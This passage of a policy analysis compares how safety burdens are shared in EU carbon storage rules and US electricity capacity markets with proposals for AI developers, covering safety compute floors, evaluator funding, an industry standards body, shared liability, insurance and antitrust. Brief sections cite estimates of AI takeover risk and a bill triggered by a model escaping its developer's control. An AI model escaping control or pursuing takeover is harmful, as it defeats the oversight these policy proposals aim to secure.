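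The cases do not suspend the duty, but ExxonMobil has asked an arbitration tribunal to suspend it while the tribunal considers a separate claim. The company is relying on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investors and covers older investments for 20 years after the EU's departure. Realtid's *ExxonMobil tar strid mot EU:s koldioxidkrav* reports that ExxonMobil says it wants to change the rules, not abolish them. Infostart's *Nem tetszik az ExxonMobilnak az európai szén-dioxid-szabályozás, bírósághoz fordult* (2026) adds that the Commission told a committee of governments in October 2026 about the arbitration and was preparing its response.

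Penalties are another weak point. The Act left national governments to set them by 30 June 2026. A month before that deadline, the Clean Air Task Force's *Strong Member State enforcement needed as oil and gas falls short* (2026) warned that deployment would keep lagging as long as delay cost less than compliance. Bellona's *Article 23 Penalties brief* (2026) recommends penalties that exceed the cost of complying and rise with the amount of missing capacity. Such penalties would affect companies unequally, because some international oil companies are well prepared and several regional ones are far short, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Next steps for Article 23* (2025).

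### Power plants for the worst hour

An electricity grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in its busiest hour, with a reserve for breakdowns and unusual weather. In a shortage, the grid operator generally can't cut off only the customers of suppliers that failed to pay for a reserve. A supplier could therefore free ride on the others' power plants. Much of the United States prevents this with resource adequacy rules, which require each supplier to secure a share of the capacity the whole grid needs.

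Grid planners forecast peak demand, then simulate many combinations of weather and breakdowns to find the reserve that would keep shortages to about one day in ten years. If they expect a peak of 1,000 megawatts and need a 15 per cent reserve, the total requirement is 1,150 megawatts. A supplier whose customers account for 20 per cent of the peak must provide 230 megawatts.

Suppliers can reduce their share because it depends on demand measured in only a few hours. If this supplier's customers cut their use from 200 to 150 megawatts in the measured hour, they account for 150 of the remaining 950 megawatts of demand. If the total requirement is still 1,150 megawatts, the supplier's share falls to 182 and the other suppliers must provide 48 more between them. The cut may also help the grid by lowering the real peak, but an AI developer that moved a training run to avoid a measurement date would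 shift part of its requirement to competitors without making anything safer.

How much of a supplier's share a plant covers depends on its type as well as its size. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., rates each type of plant by how much it helps when shortages are likely. For the year beginning in June 2025, the ratings were 95 per cent for nuclear plants, 62 per cent for simple gas turbines and 14 per cent for solar panels that follow the sun. If the supplier in the example owes 230 megawatts, counted after these reductions, and owns 300 megawatts of gas turbines, the turbines count as 186. It could cover the other 44 with about 46 megawatts of nuclear capacity or 314 of solar.

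Regions differ in how they obtain the capacity. In California, each supplier must show the state regulator in advance that it has contracted for enough, and can be fined if it falls short. PJM instead buys most of the capacity in an auction and bills suppliers for their shares, though a utility can provide its own. The auction acts as a gap-filling rule because it covers suppliers that have arranged no capacity themselves.

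### Capacity that failed in the cold

Plant owners must test how much their plants can produce, but a successful test doesn't guarantee power in an emergency. The grid operator PJM entered the winter of 2022 with more than enough capacity on paper. When a severe storm arrived just before Christmas, about 47,000 megawatts of capacity failed, nearly a quarter of the region's total. Most of the failed capacity was gas-fired. Equipment froze, and some plants couldn't get fuel.

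PJM's earlier ratings largely assumed that plants break down independently. If ten plants each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all ten would almost never fail at once. But extreme cold can stop many plants together. PJM later changed its ratings to account for this, which is one reason gas turbines now count for so much less than their nominal size.

PJM fines plants that earn capacity payments and then fail to perform in an emergency, and gives the money to plants that supply more than they owe. After the storm, it calculated fines of about $1.8 billion. Owners disputed the fines despite PJM's detailed contracts and hourly measurements, and a settlement cut the total by nearly a third.

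### Auctions that came up short

At its December 2025 auction for the year starting in June 2027, PJM bought enough capacity for a reserve of 14.8 per cent. Its target was 20 per cent, and it fell 6,623 megawatts short of its requirement. Data centres were the main reason, accounting for nearly 5,100 of the roughly 5,250 megawatts by which PJM had raised its forecast of peak demand from one year to the next. New power plants were not coming online fast enough to meet the added demand.

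The price reached its limit of $333.44 per megawatt per day. At that rate, the supplier in the example would pay about $28 million a year for its 230 megawatts. PJM had agreed to a price limit after an earlier auction sharply raised customers' bills. Without the limit, the price would have been about $530. PJM had already bought nearly everything on offer, so the higher price would mostly have paid existing plants more, though it might have encouraged more construction for later years.

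The grid operator MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and parts of the South, had a similar problem in April 2022. Its northern and central regions fell 1,230 megawatts short because plants had closed and expected demand had risen. Prices there reached $236.66 per megawatt per day, the maximum under its rules.

The shortfall in PJM's auction arose even though suppliers couldn't avoid paying their shares of the cost. The division rule and reliable billing had dealt with free riding, but 18 months was too little time to build power plants.

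### Comparing the two schemes

| | Carbon storage | Electricity capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying that capacity exists | Permit and at least one customer contract | Rating based on tests and expected performance in shortages |
| Proving that it works when needed | No proof of injection required by 2030 | Regular tests, and fines for failure in emergencies |
| Trading | Private agreements | Contracts and auctions with public prices |
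| Lead time | About five and a half years from shares to deadline | Three years by design in PJM, recently 11 to 18 months |

Reserved compute could be rated in much the same way as electricity. Chips that a company might take back whenever its products are busy, just when researchers need them, should count for less than chips that researchers can use without interruption. Rating an evaluator is harder, because there is no long record of failures to calculate from. A regulator could at least prevent double counting with a public register showing how many days each evaluator has promised to each company. Otherwise, several developers might name the same small evaluator in their plans, as the oil companies did with storage sites.

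Many companies could also run short of evaluators at once. If three developers release models in the same week, they may all want the same biological weapons experts. Yearly totals would not show this shortage, just as PJM's earlier ratings did not show the risk of many plants freezing together. The requirement should therefore cover the busiest weeks, even if some evaluators have less to do for the rest of the year.

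Reserved chips would be simple to test. A regulator could give a company a day's notice and see whether researchers can run a large experiment on the chips. It could test evaluators by giving them a model with a planted flaw and seeing whether they find it. A grid operator learns within hours which plants have failed, but a dangerous ability that evaluators miss may stay hidden until someone uses it. There is also no accepted equivalent of the grid's "one day in ten years" reliability standard from which to calculate how many evaluators an industry needs.

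Compute is easier to trade than evaluation. Researchers can run many experiments on another company's chips if the model's owner allows it to run there. Evaluators are less interchangeable, since a specialist in cyberattacks can't replace one in virology. Electricity markets have a similar problem when power lines can't carry enough electricity into an area, so they set a separate requirement for that area. An evaluation scheme could set a separate requirement for each specialism.

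The storage scheme would fit AI worst on lead time. Basing shares on production years earlier works for gas fields that operate for decades, but a rule based on computing power used from 2020 to 2023 would assign almost nothing to xAI, which was founded in 2023. AI shares would need more recent data and frequent updates, which would make them easier to manipulate. Companies can reassign their chips within days, but training an evaluator takes much longer. A regulator would therefore have to set targets for evaluators well before it knew which models they would test, and start checking progress early enough for companies to train more people.

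## Proposals for fixing AI companies' shares

Nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for AI companies, with a fixed industry total, a rule for dividing it and a rule for filling gaps. Researchers, companies and think tanks have proposed parts of one. Some proposals would require every developer to devote the same percentage of its computing power or research budget to safety. Others would fund evaluation through an industry body, taxes or each developer separately. One proposal would make all frontier developers liable for a catastrophe that one of them caused and could not pay for.

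### Reserving computing power

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains the most detailed plan for a safety compute floor. The group, which forecasts AI development, wrote it in the summer of 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development.

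Under the plan, the government would set two minimums for every frontier company. The company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers, and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. It could use the remaining 5 per cent as it liked, including to train more capable models. The customer minimum would slow development while letting companies earn revenue. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by giving compute to outside safety non-profits. The group offers both percentages as examples. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a quarter of the five leading laboratories' compute would be about 9 to 11 per cent of the world's supply.

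Publication is meant to spare the regulator from deciding what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects that decision to be very difficult, because companies know far more about their experiments than a regulator does and most research probably mixes safety with capabilities. Auditors would instead check that the company had published its code and results.

Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give a company a $30 million advantage over its rivals if it kept the results secret. If it has to publish them, its rivals get the same improvement and the advantage mostly disappears, but the company still pays the whole cost. It would do better to run the experiment on the 5 per cent of its compute that it can use privately. Free riding, which normally leaves safety research short of money, here gives companies a reason to keep capabilities research out of their safety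 quota.

The AI Futures Project concedes that publication could make the research less useful. Safety experiments are most relevant when they use the code and algorithms behind a company's newest models, and a company won't want to use those in work that its competitors will read. The group therefore suggests that a company could withhold code that reveals the design of its models if it got approval beforehand, and could ask auditors to let it withhold more. The auditors would see complete records and make sure that the company published any progress on capabilities.

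Companies would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if they spent it all on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the research seemed to improve safety without improving capabilities much, and then raise the minimum towards 25 per cent. Published safety research would still advance capabilities somewhat. In its modelling, the group assumes it would advance them as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them directly, in effect doubling the compute companies had left for capabilities.

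Publication also doesn't ensure that the research is good. A company that has to fill a quota would prefer experiments that reveal nothing of commercial value, and it could use up a lot of compute on large, uninformative ones. Other researchers would notice, but a regulator could not reject the work without judging its quality, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Donating the compute to non-profits would solve this problem better, since the recipients want useful results.

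The AI Futures Project considers another arrangement competitive with its own. Auditors would confirm that a company's private research concerned safety and estimate how much the company could gain from any capabilities insights in it, and the government would adjust the floor accordingly. Companies could then experiment on their newest systems without helping competitors. But either arrangement needs auditors with deep access to every company, who would also have to check that compute sold to supposed customers was not producing training data for the seller. These auditors would probably come from the same small pool as the evaluators.

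### Why a percentage is not a total

A floor of 25 per cent for every company does not determine the industry's total. Suppose three companies, X, Y and Z, have 50, 30 and 20 units of compute.

| | X reserves | Y reserves | Z reserves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each company's compute | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Z leaves, rate stays at 25% | 12.5 | 7.5 | – | 20 |
| Z leaves, rate rises to 31.25% | 15.6 | 9.4 | – | 25 |

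To keep the total at 25 units after Z has left, the regulator must raise the rate to 25/80, or 31.25 per cent. That is impossible if the companies must also use 70 per cent of their compute for customers, because the two minimums would add up to 101.25 per cent. The highest possible safety rate is then 30 per cent, which yields 24 units and leaves X and Y with no compute for anything else. To reach 25 units, the regulator would have to lower the customer minimum.

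Somebody would probably buy Z's chips. If Y bought them, the companies would again have 100 units between them, and a 25 per cent rate would again produce 25. The total falls permanently only if the chips go to an owner the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign developer or a company below the size threshold.

An American rule does not cover foreign developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind and would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It argues that the United States could use part of that year to reduce risk, then speed up again if China came close. Meanwhile, the safety compute that Chinese companies would have owed under a worldwide rule remains an orphan share.

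A uniform rate also has advantages over a divided total. Each company can calculate how much it must reserve without knowing its rivals' figures, which would avoid the secrecy dispute that troubled the European bank fund. If the companies double their compute, the amount they reserve doubles without a new law, though no one knows whether the need for safety research grows as fast. A regulator that wanted a dependable amount could set the total and recalculate the rate each year, within limits announced in advance.

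### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company's operations were to lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require every company to stay below a maximum.

The group illustrates this with an 18-month period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. It supposes that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent risk of takeover and that regulation could reduce this to around 40 per cent. With three frontier companies, each could then run an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. If the risks are independent, they would add up to 42 per cent over the 18 months, roughly matching the 40 per cent figure.

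Of the AI proposals, this one comes closest to dividing a fixed total equally, although the total is a limit on danger rather than an amount of safety work. If a fourth company joined and also ran a risk of 1 per cent a month, the combined risk would rise to about 51 per cent. To prevent that, the government would have to lower every company's limit to about 0.75 per cent a month, so the existing companies would have to become safer whenever a new one joined.

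A risk limit would reward companies for precautions that a compute rule doesn't count, such as using slower methods that are easier to inspect. But nobody can yet tell a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.75 per cent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a government could use these subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute minimum is cruder but applies to every company in the same way, so the group would introduce it before a risk limit.

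### A third of research budgets

The best-known call for a minimum rate of safety spending is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. In it, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

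This rule divides the burden in proportion to research spending. A company with a research budget of $6 billion would owe $2 billion a year whether or not it made a profit, so a laboratory that spent heavily but had not sold anything yet would still contribute. The difficulty is again deciding what counts as safety research. If the company could count $1.5 billion of its existing work on making models follow instructions, it would need to spend only another $500 million. A duty to publish could discourage such relabeling, as it would for compute, because companies keep much of their product research secret.

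No large developer appears to have adopted the one-third figure since then, or to have published accounts that would let outsiders calculate the share it actually spends on safety. Later state laws in California, New York and Illinois set no minimum for safety spending. Two years later, the Singapore Consensus still found that investment in capabilities was outpacing safety efforts. The researchers had asked companies to change their budgets voluntarily, but only the companies could see those budgets, so even one that complied would have had trouble proving it.

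### An industry-funded standards body

The leading companies favour a common institution for evaluation. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of brokers, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States.

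Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money for the proposed AI standards body, because it would need enough to hire excellent staff and run large tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He originally wanted federal oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, was the likely overseer because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026).

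The plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The three companies then decided to proceed without the government. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch or published a funding formula.

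The formula would affect how many models companies submit for testing as well as how much each company pays. Suppose the body needs $120 million a year and the three founders submit six, four and two models. With equal shares, each founder would pay $40 million. At $10 million per model, they would pay $60 million, $40 million and $20 million, in proportion to their use. But while testing is voluntary, a company could reduce its bill by submitting fewer models. Equal shares or shares based on revenue would remove that incentive, because submitting another model would not raise a company's bill.

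A voluntary body can also do little about a member that stops paying. If the founders paid equal shares and one left, the other two would owe $60 million each, and the one that left could still use any standards the body published. TechCentral reports that Hassabis expects companies to value the prestige of having their models tested as "frontier" systems. That may persuade them to join, but a well-known company would lose little prestige by leaving. Mandatory testing would give the body a way to enforce payment, because it could refuse to test the models of a company that had not paid. According to Stan, the founders have not said what enforcement powers the body will have.

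The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes dividing costs by function and keeping safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation structurally and financially separate from the start. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering organisation.

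This protects the decisions that companies would most like to influence. Writing specifications should also be much cheaper than testing models, so governments and philanthropies could probably afford it. But even with separate funding, whoever writes the specifications may have recently worked for an AI company or hope to work for one soon, because these companies employ so many of the experts.

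The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Its security costs would grow with the number of companies it tested, and a company with especially dangerous models would add more to those costs, relative to its revenue, than other companies would.

### Evaluators paid by developers or taxpayers

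Anthropic's draft federal bill takes a different approach from the standards body. Evaluators would work under the Commerce Department's supervision, and AI companies might pay their salaries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which summarises a Politico report. If each developer paid for its own evaluators, its costs would depend on how much testing it needed, and no company would have to pay for a rival's evaluators. But nobody would be responsible for ensuring that the whole industry had enough evaluators.

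Truthout objects that evaluators paid by the companies would have a conflict of interest. A legislature could reduce this conflict by having developers pay into a pool and having the Commerce Department assign the evaluators and pay them from it, an arrangement similar to the auditing experiment in Gujarat. Even independent evaluators might have limited influence under this bill, because the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies".

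Each of the six signatories of the White House accord is due to hire an auditor by 31 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, each also agreed to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Since all six have the same hiring deadline, they may compete for the same auditors, and the accord has no rule for who gets them.

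Taxpayers could fund evaluation instead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. That is about eight times the original AI Safety Fund, or roughly 25 cents per American a year. Because taxes would cover the bill, no company's contribution would depend on its compute or on how many models it released.

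Public funding makes sense to the extent that the public benefits from safer AI, but it also lets developers pass on to taxpayers a cost that their own products create. Congress could recover the money through a levy on the companies. Six equal payments of $14 million would cover the $84 million, and each would be less than 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $30 billion. As at the PCAOB, however, a levy would not stop the government from cutting the budget.

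### Paying for another company's accident

Shared residual liability would divide the cost of a disaster among AI companies after it happened. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* starts from the problem that a single AI company could be "judgment-proof", meaning it could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Once potential damages exceed everything the company owns, it has no financial reason to guard against even larger ones, because the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

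Friedman would make all the other frontier companies cover whatever the responsible company could not pay. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as compute and revenue from AI products. The proposal is modeled on the guaranty associations of American insurers, which pay policyholders when a member becomes insolvent.

Suppose a fourth company, W, causes $100 billion of damage but can pay only $40 billion. If compute alone measures risk, X, Y and Z must cover the remaining $60 billion in the ratio 50 to 30 to 20.

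| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the uncovered loss | $30 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion |
| If Z can pay only $5 billion and the others cover the rest | $34.4 billion | $20.6 billion | $5 billion | $60 billion |

The prospect of these bills would give each company a financial reason to improve its rivals' safety. If X gave W a safety tool that lowered the chance of W's accident by 0.1 percentage points, X's own expected bill would fall by $30 million, so X would gain even if sharing the tool cost it $10 million. Y's expected bill would fall by $18 million and Z's by $12 million, so either of them would also gain by paying the $10 million. Each might still wait for another to pay, which is why Friedman suggests that companies could form mutual insurers or agree to develop and share safety methods.

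Making a careful company pay for a careless rival seems unfair, and Friedman answers that less risky companies would pay less. That works only if the formula measures care, but compute and revenue mostly measure size. Under a formula based on compute, the company with the most compute would owe the largest share even if it were careful. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which Friedman cites as a precedent, combines several financial and risk measures to decide what to charge American banks. An AI formula would need similar measures, such as the results of independent evaluations.

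Whatever the formula, the companies could not pay for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an engineered virus could be worse. Companies that expected such an accident to bankrupt all of them would have no financial reason to worry about its exact size. The scheme would help most with disasters that one company could not pay for but several could.

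*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours compulsory insurance instead. Cristian Trout, who wrote it and works for an AI insurance company, recommends a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few large developers only against catastrophes. The law would prevent a developer from using an insurer that it owned and that covered nobody else. The insurer could inspect developers, charge riskier ones more and refuse to cover those that ignored its safety rules.

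Insurers collect premiums before an accident, so a company that goes bankrupt has at least paid its earlier premiums. Under shared liability, a bankrupt company would leave an orphan share when the victims needed the money. But an insurer would have to set premiums for disasters that have never occurred, and a developer with insurance might take less care. Trout argues that, under the right rules, inspections and conditions on cover can more than offset this reduction in care. Neither insurance nor shared liability guarantees any particular amount of safety research or number of evaluators, since companies could decide how to reduce their exposure.

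### What competitors may agree on

Companies that divided a safety requirement among themselves could break American antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines safety agreements under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

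Applied to rules for sharing a safety burden, Felstead's analysis suggests the following.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One company decides alone to reserve compute | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies fund safety research together | Rule of reason |
| Companies agree to limit compute for new models | May count as restricting output, which is usually illegal |
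| Companies agree on a surcharge to pay for safety | Price fixing, which is illegal whatever the purpose |
| A law sets each company's duty | No violation when companies comply |

The antitrust risk of the compute proposal depends on who makes the rule. If the government ordered every company to use 95 per cent of its compute for customers and safety research, the companies could comply without antitrust risk. But if the companies agreed to the same rule by contract, a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict the development of new models. Felstead warns that even separate contracts with a common auditor could act as a joint restriction if one company's failed test obliged the others to pause.

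A shared research fund would carry less antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and ventures that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. The Act doesn't protect sharing sales or cost information that the venture does not reasonably need. Companies that split costs in proportion to revenue should therefore probably give their figures to an independent accountant and not to one another.

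Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a court challenge, but uncertainty may still discourage companies from attempting it. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Even those guidelines would have given the largest developers little assurance, because they generally protected ventures whose members had at most 20 per cent of a market, or research ventures that faced at least three comparable independent efforts.

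Congress could exempt the exchange of information about dangerous models from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015, or allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. The antitrust agencies could act faster by issuing new guidelines or telling companies how they would view a particular plan. But customers and competitors can bring their own antitrust cases, and a new administration can change the guidance. A law that sets how the requirement is divided would therefore give companies more certainty than permission to negotiate the division themselves.

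### Whether common duties favour large companies

Smaller developers have another reason to distrust rules that the largest ones negotiate. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who writes them and whose interests they protect.

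Any duty with a fixed cost weighs more heavily on small companies. A $5 million yearly audit would take half the revenue of a start-up that earned $10 million a year, but less than 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earned $30 billion. Thresholds can exempt the smallest companies. Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and the three state laws already have revenue thresholds. Above the threshold, shares based on size prevent a medium-sized company from owing as much as the largest one.

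Proportional shares may still favour the largest developer if a competitive model takes some minimum amount of compute to train. The table shows how much compute X, Y and Z would have left for developing new models if each had to use 70 per cent of its compute for customers and they reserved 25 units for safety in total.

| Company | Compute | Left with a flat 25% rate | Left if the first 10 units are exempt | Left if the first 2 units are exempt |
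|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Y | 30 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Z | 20 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

If training a leading model takes 2 units, only X can do it under the flat rate. Exempting each company's first 10 units from the safety floor reverses the order, so only Z, the smallest company, can. The exemption has such a large effect because the companies have only 5 units left between them, so even a small change in a safety share is large by comparison. A floor of 5 per cent without the customer minimum would distort competition far less, which is another reason to start low.

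Under the Institute for Progress's criteria for AI policy, rules should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or create a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Exempting too many developers would conflict with the first criterion, because a company just below the threshold could spend nothing on safety while competing with companies that had to pay for it.

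Thresholds and size-based shares address Gomez's complaint about cost but not the one about control. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for the whole standards body and still gain from it if its tests suited the way they build and sell models. A developer that publishes its model weights, for example, cannot withdraw the model after a failed test. Seats for open-source representatives and a majority of independent members would reduce this danger. A cap on any one company's share of the budget would also reduce it, though smaller developers would then have to pay more for their influence.
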